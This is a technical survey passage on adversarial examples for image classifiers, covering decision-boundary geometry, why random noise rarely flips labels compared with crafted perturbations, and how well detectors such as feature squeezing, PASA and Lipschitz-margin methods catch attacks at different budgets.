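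The factor is √d when m = 1, which is pure noise, and 1 when m = d, which is an ordinary attack. When m = 0.01d, the attacker gives up 99% of the directions but needs a perturbation only 10 times as large, so a mostly random change can still fool the network. In one demonstration, the allowed directions were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, and d/m was 228. The network misclassified the resulting photograph, which looked the same as the original.

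The √(d/m) factor is for flat boundaries, but neural networks have curved ones. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. If that radius is large enough compared with the distance to the boundary, the √(d/m) rule still holds up to a constant factor. For m = 0.01d, the radius has to be at least about 500 times the distance. The requirement gets stricter as m shrinks and is strictest for pure noise.

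They tested the rule on four networks, with 1,000 images each, and compared the measured length with √(d/m) times the smallest crafted change. On average the two agreed to within 10% for every m from d down to d/100. This is good evidence that the boundaries are close to flat at that scale. It is weaker evidence for pure noise, where m is far smaller and the condition on curvature is much harder to meet. They did not compute the curvature of the whole boundary, which is difficult in so many dimensions. In two-dimensional slices, the boundary looked nearly flat except where three classes met.

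A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces that a straight line through an image crosses. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions, the opposite of what one would expect if the network were linear around each image. This counts against a literal reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. But a line can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly the same, and the √(d/m) rule requires only that the boundary be roughly flat, not that the score rise linearly.

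### How rarely noise finds an error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned the geometry into probabilities. Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary, and noise moves it to a random point within distance R, where R is at least r. The probability that the label changes is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

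| R as a multiple of r | CIFAR-10 | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | below 10⁻³²⁸ |
| 25 | 4% | 2 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| 50 | 27% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Noise ten times as long as a successful attack would almost never cause an error, and for the larger image even noise fifty times as long is not enough. The bound becomes loose only when the noise length R approaches √d times the attack length r, where d is the input dimension.

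This first theorem concerns one image. To cover whole classes, Sutton and colleagues assume that the images of each class lie in a ball of radius 1, that the two centres are 2r apart, and that no small region holds a large share of the images. They also assume that the boundary is the flat surface midway between the centres. For r = 0.05, d = 3,072 and images spread evenly through the balls, their bounds guarantee an accuracy of at least 98.9%, and a crafted change of length 0.15 can fool the classifier on practically every image. Random changes of up to the same length lead to a wrong label at most 5.5% of the time, including images that were already misclassified. A more general theorem does not require the balls and allows a curved boundary, as long as there is a limit on how steeply it tilts.

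The most important assumption is the gap between typical images and the boundary. Suppose instead that each class fills half of a ball and the two flat faces touch. The distance from a typical image to the boundary then falls like 1/√d, as does the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary, so the probability that noise changes a label does not shrink as the dimension d grows.

The theorem also holds R fixed as d grows, but random changes of ±8/255 to every value get longer as the image gets bigger. Their typical movement along w stays at 8/255 (0.031), so noise with a fixed strength per pixel does not become harmless in larger images. A crafted change can move up to √d × 8/255 along w, so the gap between it and noise can grow with image size.

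Sutton and colleagues tested the prediction on real networks. For each image on which an attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the attack, and counted the image if any of them changed its label. In the median two-class CIFAR-10 problem, they counted 0.17%, 2.57% and 40.57% of test images for the three sizes. On ImageNet photographs, with the ball 10 times as large, they counted 2.5% for a ResNet-50 and 1.4% for a VGG-19.

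Noise is inefficient, but less so than the flat-boundary formula predicts. At ten times the attack's size, the formula gives each draw a 1 in 10 million chance of crossing the boundary, so 2,000 draws should succeed on at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they succeeded on 40%. One likely reason is that the attack did not find the shortest route to the boundary. If the true distance were about 63% of the attack's length, a flat boundary would give roughly 40%. That would not explain the successes at five times the attack's size, where a flat boundary would still give almost none, so either the attack did much worse on some images or the boundaries curve towards them.

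### Adversarial examples as the nearest errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples follow from the mistakes classifiers make on noisy images. In many dimensions, even a small rate of such mistakes means that there is an error close to the original image. On this view, an adversarial example is the closest point to the original in the same region of errors that noise sometimes reaches.

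If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from a clean image to the nearest error is σq. Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value, and q is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal random variable exceeds as often as the classifier errs on noisy copies. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of copies with σ = 0.1, then q = 2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

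Ford and colleagues tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away, and PGD found one at 0.12. A single noisy copy lies about 2.8 from the original, but the average of many misclassified copies was only 0.33 away and was still misclassified. Averaging cancels the movements that differ from copy to copy and keeps the movement they share, which is towards the boundary.

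Part of the argument holds even if the boundary is not flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within σq of an error. This distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. However, the theorem does not guarantee an error near the clean photograph, only near noisy copies. Resistance to small perturbations also does not guarantee accuracy under noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network turning grey values into black or white, which makes the flat-boundary approximation fail.

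The two accounts agree on the geometry. With R set to 24 times the distance, Sutton and colleagues' bound allows an error rate of up to 3%, which is consistent with the 1% in Ford and colleagues' example. The accounts differ mainly in the length of the noise they consider. Sutton and colleagues consider noise a few times longer than an attack, which causes almost no errors, while Ford and colleagues consider noise roughly √d times longer, which causes enough errors to estimate where the nearest one is.

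Studies disagree about whether training with noise helps a network resist attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy. Different noise levels and networks may explain some of the disagreement, but neither result supports replacing adversarial training with noise.

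### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Attacks disturb a network much more than noise does, yet strong noise is often easier to detect than a good attack. Both can be true because the comparison depends on what is held fixed and on whether the original input is available.

Crafted changes move the features more than random noise of the same size, but the ratio of total feature movement is smaller than √d, where d is the number of pixel values. In the MNIST measurements of Liu and colleagues, the ratio was 2.7 to 2.8, while √d is 28. The √d factor applies to movement along one direction, and noise also moves the features a little in every other direction. For a linear map from d pixel values to k features, with k smaller than d, the largest possible feature movement is between √(d/k) and √d times the typical movement under noise of the same Euclidean length. With 150,528 pixel values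 and 512 features, the range is 17 to 388. An attack that aims only at the label may move the features much less than the largest possible amount.

To change a network's prediction, random noise has to be far larger than a crafted perturbation, which makes it easier to notice. In the CIFAR-10 example with a 1% error rate, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps out of 255 in every value. It makes a picture visibly grainy but changes the prediction only one time in a hundred. The crafted perturbation works every time, and its length of 0.23 is only about one step per value if spread evenly.

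Without the original image, a detector can measure where the features ended up but not how far they moved. Suppose a network has two features and picks class a when the first is larger. Ordinary images of class a lie around (10, 0) and those of class b around (0, 10). An attack moves one image of class a from (10, 0) to (1, 9), close to ordinary images of class b. Strong noise moves another from the same point to (6, −5), which is not close to either class.

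| | Distance moved | Distance to the nearest class centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 12.7 | 1.4 | b (wrong) |
| Strong noise | 6.4 | 6.4 | a (right) |

A paired comparison ranks the attacked image as more unusual than the noisy one, but a detector that compares features with those of stored images ranks them the other way round, because the attacked image's features look like those of an ordinary member of class b. The numbers are invented, but Asadi and colleagues found the same drift towards a wrong class in the deeper layers of VGG-16.

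One way to tell attacks from random noise is to check whether an image or its features fit the predicted label. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, with separate weights for each class. They rebuild each image with the weights for its predicted class and measure the error. If an attack makes the classifier call a cat a dog, the autoencoder rebuilds the cat with the dog weights, and the error is large. Random noise usually leaves the predicted class correct, so the rebuilt image stays close to the input. The method works on pixels, but the same principle applies to features. Noise strong enough to change the predicted class would be harder to tell from an attack.

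### Detectors tested on noise and attacks together

Most detection papers compare attacked images only with clean ones, so their results cannot show whether a detector responds specifically to attacks or to any disturbance. Several recent experiments also include images with random noise.

Yun and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet and a threshold that flags 5% of clean images. The detector combines two scores. One measures how badly small auxiliary networks rebuild earlier features from the last ones, and the other measures how much the output changes under mild image transformations.

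| Change to the image | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Random noise, 4/255 | 4.8% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 4.5% |
| Random noise, 32/255 | 17.5% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 84.8% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.3% |

The noise and the attacks have the same budget at 8/255, so the detector passes a direct test of the first comparison. The rise at 32/255 fits the third comparison, since strong noise starts to look unlike the clean images used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues kept only the noisy images whose predicted label had not changed, so the figures exclude any noise that caused an error.

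*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports similar success with Gaussian noise from CIFAR-C, a collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a detection accuracy of 96.43% and an AUROC of 0.99. Gaussian noise is only one of the corruptions in CIFAR-C, which also includes blur, fog and JPEG compression.

Weak random noise can be harder to distinguish from an attack than strong noise. In a control experiment, *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares how several fake-image detectors respond to attacked images and to real images with harmless changes. It measures the cosine similarity between the two patterns of response, where 1 means that they point the same way. The similarity was 0.890 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and 0.682 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The control used only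 twenty real images, so the exact values are uncertain, but the result suggests that small random changes do not always look harmless to detectors.

Noise can also help detect attacks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), on medical scans, adds Gaussian noise of a few per cent to each image and compares the predictions before and after. This noise is small relative to the image but large relative to a crafted perturbation. On a clean image the prediction shifts only slightly, and in no particular direction, as expected from the √d argument. On an attacked image the noise may disrupt the perturbation's effect. How well this works should depend on how far the attack has pushed the image past the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, noise brings the image back across less than half the time, and almost never if the image is many standard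 deviations of the noise past the boundary. Larger shifts back towards the right class would require a boundary that curves around the adversarial example.

The early layers can't damp noise that enters partway through the network. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies a network split between two machines, where the first sends its features to the second over an unreliable connection. Its detector flagged very few harmless inputs as adversarial when the features arrived intact, but many once the connection added bursts of noise. If there are fewer features than pixel values, a random change to the features also overlaps more with the directions that matter than a random change to the pixels does.

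## Why smaller perturbations are harder to detect

A detector that lacks the original image can use only the position of the features h. These features vary a great deal across clean images, so a small movement can leave h well inside the range that clean images cover. A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of how large the movement has to be to be detectable.

### A shift in a cloud of features

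Suppose the penultimate vectors of clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. Suppose also that an attack moves every vector by the same Δh. The vectors of the attacked images then follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix but with mean μ + Δh.

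The separability of the two clouds is

d′ = √(Δhᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δh).

d′ is the length of the shift in units of the natural spread. If the features vary independently, we divide each part of the shift by that feature's standard deviation before computing the length. For example, if two features have standard deviations of 1 and 2, a shift of 2 units in each gives d′ = √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2.

If the detector knows Δh and Σ, the best score it can use is Δhᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, a weighted sum of the features. After rescaling, this score follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 for clean images and an identical curve d′ higher for attacked ones. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so

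AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The TPR at a fixed FPR follows from the same two curves.

| d′ | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |

For small perturbations, h moves roughly in proportion to the change in the pixels, so halving the budget roughly halves d′. An attack with a d′ of 2 at 8/255 has a d′ of about 1 at 4/255 and 0.5 at 2/255. Between 8/255 and 2/255, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.64, and the share of attacks caught at a 1% FPR falls from 37% to 3%.

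A paired comparison avoids this problem. Subtracting the original image's features removes the differences between images, so even a tiny movement is detectable.

### When the detector does not know the direction

Attacks on different images move h in different directions, and a detector built without examples of attacks doesn't know any of them. It can still measure the total deviation from the centre of the cloud:

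D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

With 512 features, D² averages 512 for clean images and has a standard deviation of 32. An attack adds d′² to the average. A shift of d′ = 3 therefore adds 9, less than a third of a standard deviation, and the AUROC is only about 0.58. The other 511 directions add only natural variation, which hides the shift.

| d′ | AUROC, direction known | AUROC, total deviation over 512 features |
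|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 8 | above 0.99 | 0.91 |

Reducing the budget also hurts a detector based on total deviation more than one that knows the direction. The total deviation's signal is d′², so halving the budget cuts it to a quarter. Going from d′ = 8 to d′ = 4 makes no practical difference to the detector that knows the direction, but it lowers the AUROC of the total deviation from 0.91 to 0.64.

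Most detectors fall between these two cases. A detector trained on attacked images learns something about the directions in which attacks usually move h. The network's last layer also narrows them down, since only nine directions of h affect the comparisons between logits in a ten-class network. If an attack moved h only within those nine, a detector that measured the deviation within them would reach an AUROC of about 0.86 at d′ = 3.

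### When clean images vary in the same direction

The nine directions are less helpful than this suggests, because clean images can vary widely along them. If clean images have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, a shift of 3 units gives d′ = 3 and an AUROC of 0.98. With a standard deviation of 6, the same shift gives d′ = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.64. A detector that also doesn't know the direction then does little better than chance.

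Training pushes the features of different classes apart along the directions that separate their logits, so clean images should vary a lot along those directions. An attack has to move features along the same directions to change the label, so the movement it needs is likely to lie where natural variation is large.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues give a more hopeful account of perturbations in input space in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They build on Tanay and Griffin's proposal that adversarial examples arise where a class boundary runs close to the natural images and almost parallel to them, which is most likely in directions where natural images vary little. A small step off the natural images in such a direction changes the label, but it is also unusual, so a detector could learn to recognise it. In terms of the model, a short shift can still have a large d′ if Σ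 is small along it.

Natural variation between images affects a detector that works on pixels. In *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, Kumar (2018) treats each image as a matrix, splits it into components ordered by strength, and adds up the squared strengths of the weakest ones. A perturbation changes these components proportionally more than the stronger ones. The test flags an image if its sum is outside the range that covers the middle 90% of clean training images, which gives a false positive rate of about 10%.

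For MNIST digits, the top of that range is 0.0027, and the test caught every attacked digit at budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have more fine detail, the top is 0.008, and the test caught 90% at a budget of 0.01. Kumar also calculates that the signal shrinks with the square of the budget, as the total deviation does. The test failed on FGSM images with a budget of 0.0001, but this matters little in practice because, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that budget is about a fortieth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

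### Where the model is too simple

The penultimate features of real networks do not form one Gaussian cloud. In a ResNet they are averages of nonnegative values, and the images of each class tend to form their own cluster. Using a separate cloud for each class would reduce the natural spread and increase d′, but a detector has to choose the cloud from the predicted label, which is wrong for an attacked image.

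Real attacks also move some images more than others, so the attacked images need not have the same spread as the clean ones. The detector must also estimate Σ, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features. This estimate is least reliable in directions with little variation, and Σ⁻¹ gives those directions the most weight. If clean images produce extreme scores more often than a normal distribution would, the table's TPRs at low FPRs are too optimistic. The table is best read as a guide to how shift, spread and direction interact, not as a prediction for any particular network.

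### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

Minimum-norm attacks keep the shift as small as the image allows. DeepFool, as Metzen and colleagues describe it, repeats three steps:

1. It replaces the classifier with a linear approximation around the current image and finds the nearest class boundary.
2. It takes the smallest step that crosses this approximate boundary.
3. It checks the real classifier, and stops if the predicted class has changed.

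The image therefore ends up only just on the wrong side of the boundary. In the earlier example, class a led class b by 6, and h had to move 4 units to reach the boundary. An attack that stops after 4.1 units leaves b ahead by 0.15, which gives b a probability of about 54% if only these two classes matter. A fixed-budget attack that moves h by 12 units in the same direction leaves b ahead by 12, which gives b a probability of almost 100%.

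Some clean images also get scores of 54% and 46%, because the object is blurred, partly hidden or unlike the training examples. A detector that flags every near-even output would catch the minimum-norm attack, but it would flag these images too. A detector that looks for unusually large movements or unusually confident mistakes would miss the attack, which produces neither.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared two detectors:

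- Their own combines four small networks that read the logits. For each image, it weights the four so as to limit the worst-case error.
- NSS (natural scene statistics) reads statistics of the pixel values that natural images tend to follow and that a perturbation may disturb.

Neither the logit detector nor NSS reads the penultimate vector directly, though the logits are weighted sums of its entries. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the logit detector's AUROC was 0.53 and NSS's was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Against DeepFool, the figures were 0.82 and 0.57. Both detectors did better against PGD with a Euclidean budget of 1, at 0.99 and 0.84. Granese and colleagues discarded every attacked image that kept its label, so failed attacks do not explain the low figures.

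Another of their results suggests that an undecided output helps an attack evade detection even when the perturbation is large. They ran PGD with four objectives, one of which rewards spreading the probability over many classes. As the Euclidean budget grew, the logit detector's AUROC levelled off at about 0.93 under that objective but climbed to 0.99 under the other three. At the smallest budgets, however, the undecided outputs were easier to detect than the others.

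### Detection at different budgets

Miller and colleagues point out that an attacker who makes the perturbation larger to raise the success rate may also make the attack easier to detect. The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from Granese and colleagues, who ran PGD on CIFAR-10 under a limit on ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes to the image's values. A limit of 5, spread over an image's 3,072 values, allows an average change of about 0.4 steps out of 255 per value.

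| Budget (sum of changes) | Average change per value, in steps of 1/255 | AUROC, logit detector | AUROC, NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, the logit detector flags 12% of clean images and NSS flags 64.5%, even at a budget of 30, the easiest case in the table. At a budget of 5, they flag 84% and 93.5% of clean images, respectively.

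The logit detector's AUROC dips at a budget of 10. It also dips under a Euclidean limit, falling from 0.68 at a budget of 0.125 to 0.62 at 0.25 before rising. This may be because the detector is scored only on successful attacks. At the smallest budget, these are mostly images that were already close to a decision boundary, so the AUROCs at the two budgets are measured on different sets of images.

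Attacks at the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255 are relatively easy to detect, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.92, about the same as at a Euclidean budget of 1.5. But much smaller perturbations can still fool a network. In tests by Yun and colleagues, Euclidean PGD cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 to 40% at a budget of 0.1, 6% at 0.2 and 0.7% at 0.3. At a budget of 0.3125, Granese and colleagues' detectors had AUROCs of only 0.67 and 0.59. The networks differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it seems an attack can succeed on nearly every image at a size where these detectors do poorly.

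Yun and colleagues tested their own detector at a perturbation budget of 0.6, the first budget they tried at which the network misclassified every image, and reported an AUROC of 0.98. This is a reasonable way to choose a budget, but it favours the detector. Halving the budget would have reduced the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point.

People also find small perturbations harder to notice. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in copies attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. Most spotted the change at 4/255, and more than 80% did at 8/255.

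These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the participants knew that some pictures had been altered, had seen examples beforehand and could compare versions of the same bird. Even the smallest perturbations, made with AutoAttack at 1/255, cut a normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy on these birds from 74% to 0.15%. So most papers report good detection at a budget where a person would often notice the perturbation anyway, and detectors do worst on the perturbations that people miss.

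### Training at one budget and testing at another

Detectors may do poorly at small budgets partly because of how they are trained. Granese and colleagues trained their logit networks on PGD images with a maximum-norm budget of 0.125 (about 32/255), far larger than the perturbations at the top of the table.

Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to a layer of a trained 32-layer ResNet and trained the detector to separate clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. A detector trained at a large budget did poorly on small ones, while a detector trained at a small budget worked reasonably well on larger ones.

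The Gaussian model explains at least some of this asymmetry. Suppose large perturbations have d′ = 6 and small ones have d′ = 2, in the same direction. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images puts the threshold halfway between the two groups.

| Trained on | Threshold | Accuracy on small perturbations | Accuracy on large perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (d′ = 6) | 3 | 58% | above 99% |
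| Small (d′ = 2) | 1 | 84% | 92% |

The detector trained on large perturbations misses most of the small ones because they fall below its threshold. The other detector loses accuracy on large perturbations only because of false alarms. A badly placed threshold can't be the only cause, because the logit detector's AUROC was also low at small budgets. If it were, lowering the threshold would solve the problem, and the AUROC would not depend on the training budget. Either the small perturbations were hard to detect however the detector was trained, or training on large ones made the detector rely on the wrong features.

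Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a VGG-16 network on ten ImageNet classes and found the same general pattern, except in one case where training on the smaller budget was worse. That case was an iterative attack with a Euclidean budget of 400 on the 0-to-255 scale, which changes each value by about one step on average. A detector trained on this attack did no better than chance, but one trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognised the weaker version with 78% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues conclude that the weaker attack was detectable in principle and that the training got stuck. The 78% figure is imprecise because there were only 500 clean test images, but it is well above chance. Starting with large perturbations and then moving to smaller ones might avoid the problem, though they did not try it.

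Training on minimum-norm attacks gave mixed results. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM was 61% accurate on the Euclidean version of DeepFool, while one trained on the maximum-norm version of DeepFool was 81% to 91% accurate on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks. The best layer for attaching the detector was a middle one for FGSM and the iterative attacks, and a later one for DeepFool. This gives some support for using deep features to detect very small perturbations, although it comes from a single network.

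### When larger perturbations are harder to detect

Detection does not always improve as the perturbation budget grows. Yun and colleagues tested their two detection scores on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, using FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square Attack. With larger budgets, detection generally improved for the score based on rebuilding earlier features and for the two scores combined, but it often got worse for the score based on how much the output changes under mild transformations.

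Yun and colleagues designed the output score to emphasise images near a decision boundary by weighting it with the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. A larger budget can move an image far past the boundary, where the prediction is confident and mild transformations no longer change it. This may explain the fall, though the sweep does not test that explanation. The detectors in this sweep also had less training than those in the main results. Even so, the two scores cover different budget ranges, which is a good reason to combine them.

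Some detectors do worse at large budgets because their training or calibration covered only smaller ones. NSS, which Granese and colleagues trained at about 8/255, had an AUROC above 0.99 on FGSM images at twice that budget, but its AUROC fell to 0.85 at a budget of 0.5 for two of the four attack objectives. Kumar's test, which uses no attacked images, also got worse on CIFAR-10, catching 90% of attacks at a budget of 0.01 and about 80% at 0.3. Neither drop matters much in practice, because anyone looking at the picture would notice a change of 0.3 or more to every pixel value.

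The type of attack can matter more than the size of the perturbation. At a budget of 0.125, NSS had an AUROC above 0.99 on PGD images but only 0.09 on Square Attack images. An AUROC of 0.09 means that the detector usually scored attacked images lower than clean ones.

A detector can also be designed to be strongest against small perturbations. If an attacked image and its original have different labels and are at most ε apart, a decision boundary crosses the line between them, so the attacked image is within ε of a boundary. A detector that flags every image within ε of a boundary will therefore catch every successful attack of size ε or less. It doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly, because the top class's lead and a Lipschitz constant give a lower limit on the distance to it.

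*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents detectors that caught almost all attacks with limited Euclidean budgets, including at least 98.8% on ImageNet. They can miss attacks with larger budgets, which may lie far from any boundary. Raising ε to cover those attacks makes the detectors flag more clean images. On MNIST, the false positive rate stayed below 3% for ε up to 0.2, then rose to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On ImageNet, it reached as much as 55% at 1.0.

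Here, the difficulty of detecting small perturbations leads to false alarms instead of missed attacks, because the detector flags everything near a decision boundary, including clean but ambiguous images. All of these results are for attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who targets it benefits from a larger perturbation budget, which leaves more room to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

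## Detectors that compare an input with a stand-in for the original

As Jonas and Evans point out, a deployed detector cannot directly compare an input with the image the attacker started from, because it doesn't have that image. The stand-in for the original can be an altered copy of the input or a prediction of what the input's features should be.

Even comparing an input with the true original would not make detection perfect, because harmless edits also change an image. Yun and colleagues set a joint threshold on the growth A_k and the output's instability that flagged about 5% of harmlessly changed images and 88% of attacked ones. A stand-in adds more error because it differs from the original even when the image has not been attacked.

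### A smoothed copy of the image

An ordinary photograph usually keeps its label when it loses some fine detail, while many attacks depend on that detail. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on this difference. They call an operation that removes detail a squeezer. The detector works in four steps:

1. Make several squeezed copies of the input x. One squeezer stores each colour value with fewer bits, for example 5 instead of 8, which leaves 32 levels instead of 256. Another replaces each value with the median of a small window. A third, non-local means, averages patches that look alike.
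2. Run x and each copy x_sq through the classifier and record the class probabilities p.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, ‖p(x) − p(x_sq)‖₁. The result lies between 0 and 2.
4. Use the largest result as the detector score, and flag x if the score is above a threshold that at most 5% of clean images exceed.

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a cat, and gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which is above the CIFAR-10 detector's threshold of 1.14, so the detector flags the image. If the copy gets 60% and 40%, the score is 0.6 and the image passes.

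The method relies on squeezing having little effect on clean images, and whether it does depends on the dataset. Cutting MNIST digits to one bit per pixel hardly changes them, so a threshold of 0.0005 is enough, and this squeezer alone caught 90% of attacks. Cutting CIFAR-10 photographs to one bit per colour channel ruins them, so the threshold has to rise to 1.9997, and the squeezer caught 1.3% of attacks.

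It also assumes that squeezing undoes the attack. The results below are for the best combination of three squeezers on each dataset and include only attacks that fooled the classifier.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (Euclidean) | 100% | 92% to 100% |
| DeepFool | 77% | 79% |
| Repeated FGSM | 55% | 64% |
| FGSM | 21% | 43% |
| Clean images flagged | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Each detection rate comes from about 50 images, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the gap between 100% and 21% is too large for that. Surprisingly, the stronger attack, Carlini–Wagner, is detected more often than FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector misses FGSM examples because their perturbations are larger and the squeezers work best on small ones. If smoothing leaves most of the perturbation in place, the smoothed copy gets the same wrong label as the input, and the score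 stays near zero.

Detection also depends heavily on the threshold. When Xu and colleagues raised it until only 1.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images exceeded it, the detection rate over all attacks fell from 85% to 62%.

Jonas and Evans kept the squeezed copy but compared it with the input at every activation layer:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ d_cos(g_l(x), g_l(x_sq)), summed over the layers l = 1, …, n.

Here g_l(x) is the output of layer l and d_cos is the cosine distance. They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images using FGSM with ε = 0.1. The best single squeezer, median smoothing over 2 × 2 windows, caught 12% of them when it compared only the class probabilities. The average over layers caught 98%. The false positive rate was below 5% in both cases. An input and its smoothed copy can have quite different features and still get the same wrong label, and the average over layers measures that difference.

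The improvement is large, but it comes from one attack on one network at one perturbation budget, and that budget is large enough to give a median filter a lot to remove. Jonas and Evans call their results preliminary. They did not report results for small perturbations, minimum-norm attacks or an attacker who knows the detector, and they did not run the detector on images with random noise. A median filter removes random noise too, so a harmless but noisy image might well get a high score.

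### A noisy copy of the image

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add noise instead of removing detail. Their detector makes one noisy copy x̃ and computes two scores:

- Prediction sensitivity, ‖z(x̃) − z(x)‖₁, is the total change in the logits.
- Attribution sensitivity, ‖IG(x̃) − IG(x)‖₁, is the total change in the integrated gradients, which divide a class score F among the pixel values.

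The integrated gradient of pixel value i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − u_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂_i F(u + α(x − u)) dα,

where u is a neutral baseline image. The integral averages the gradient along the straight path from u to x. Bhusal and colleagues show that in a one-layer network the attribution sensitivity is proportional to the change in the output. In that case it adds little to the first score, though it may add more in a deep network.

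Noise changes the logits of attacked images more than those of clean images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the smaller change to attacked images of this kind lying far from any decision boundary, where a little noise makes no difference. They found that the logits changed least for the largest perturbation budgets, which supports this explanation.

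Feature squeezing has the same problem. In tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC against PGD was 0.25 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.13 at 32/255. The attacked images were more stable under squeezing than the clean ones, so a detector that flagged unusual stability would have scored 0.87 at the larger budget. That detector would miss minimum-norm attacks, which stop so close to the decision boundary that squeezing easily changes the network's output.

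This makes it harder to set up such a detector from clean images alone, which is the main attraction of PASA. Its thresholds come from clean images, but someone has to decide whether to flag high scores or low ones, and Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level by checking which level detected attacks best. The standard deviations they chose range from 0.5% of the pixel range on MNIST to 35% on ImageNet.

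They averaged the AUROC over 14 attack settings and compared PASA with feature squeezing and with MagNet, an older detector that rebuilds each image with an autoencoder:

| Dataset and network | Feature squeezing | MagNet | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

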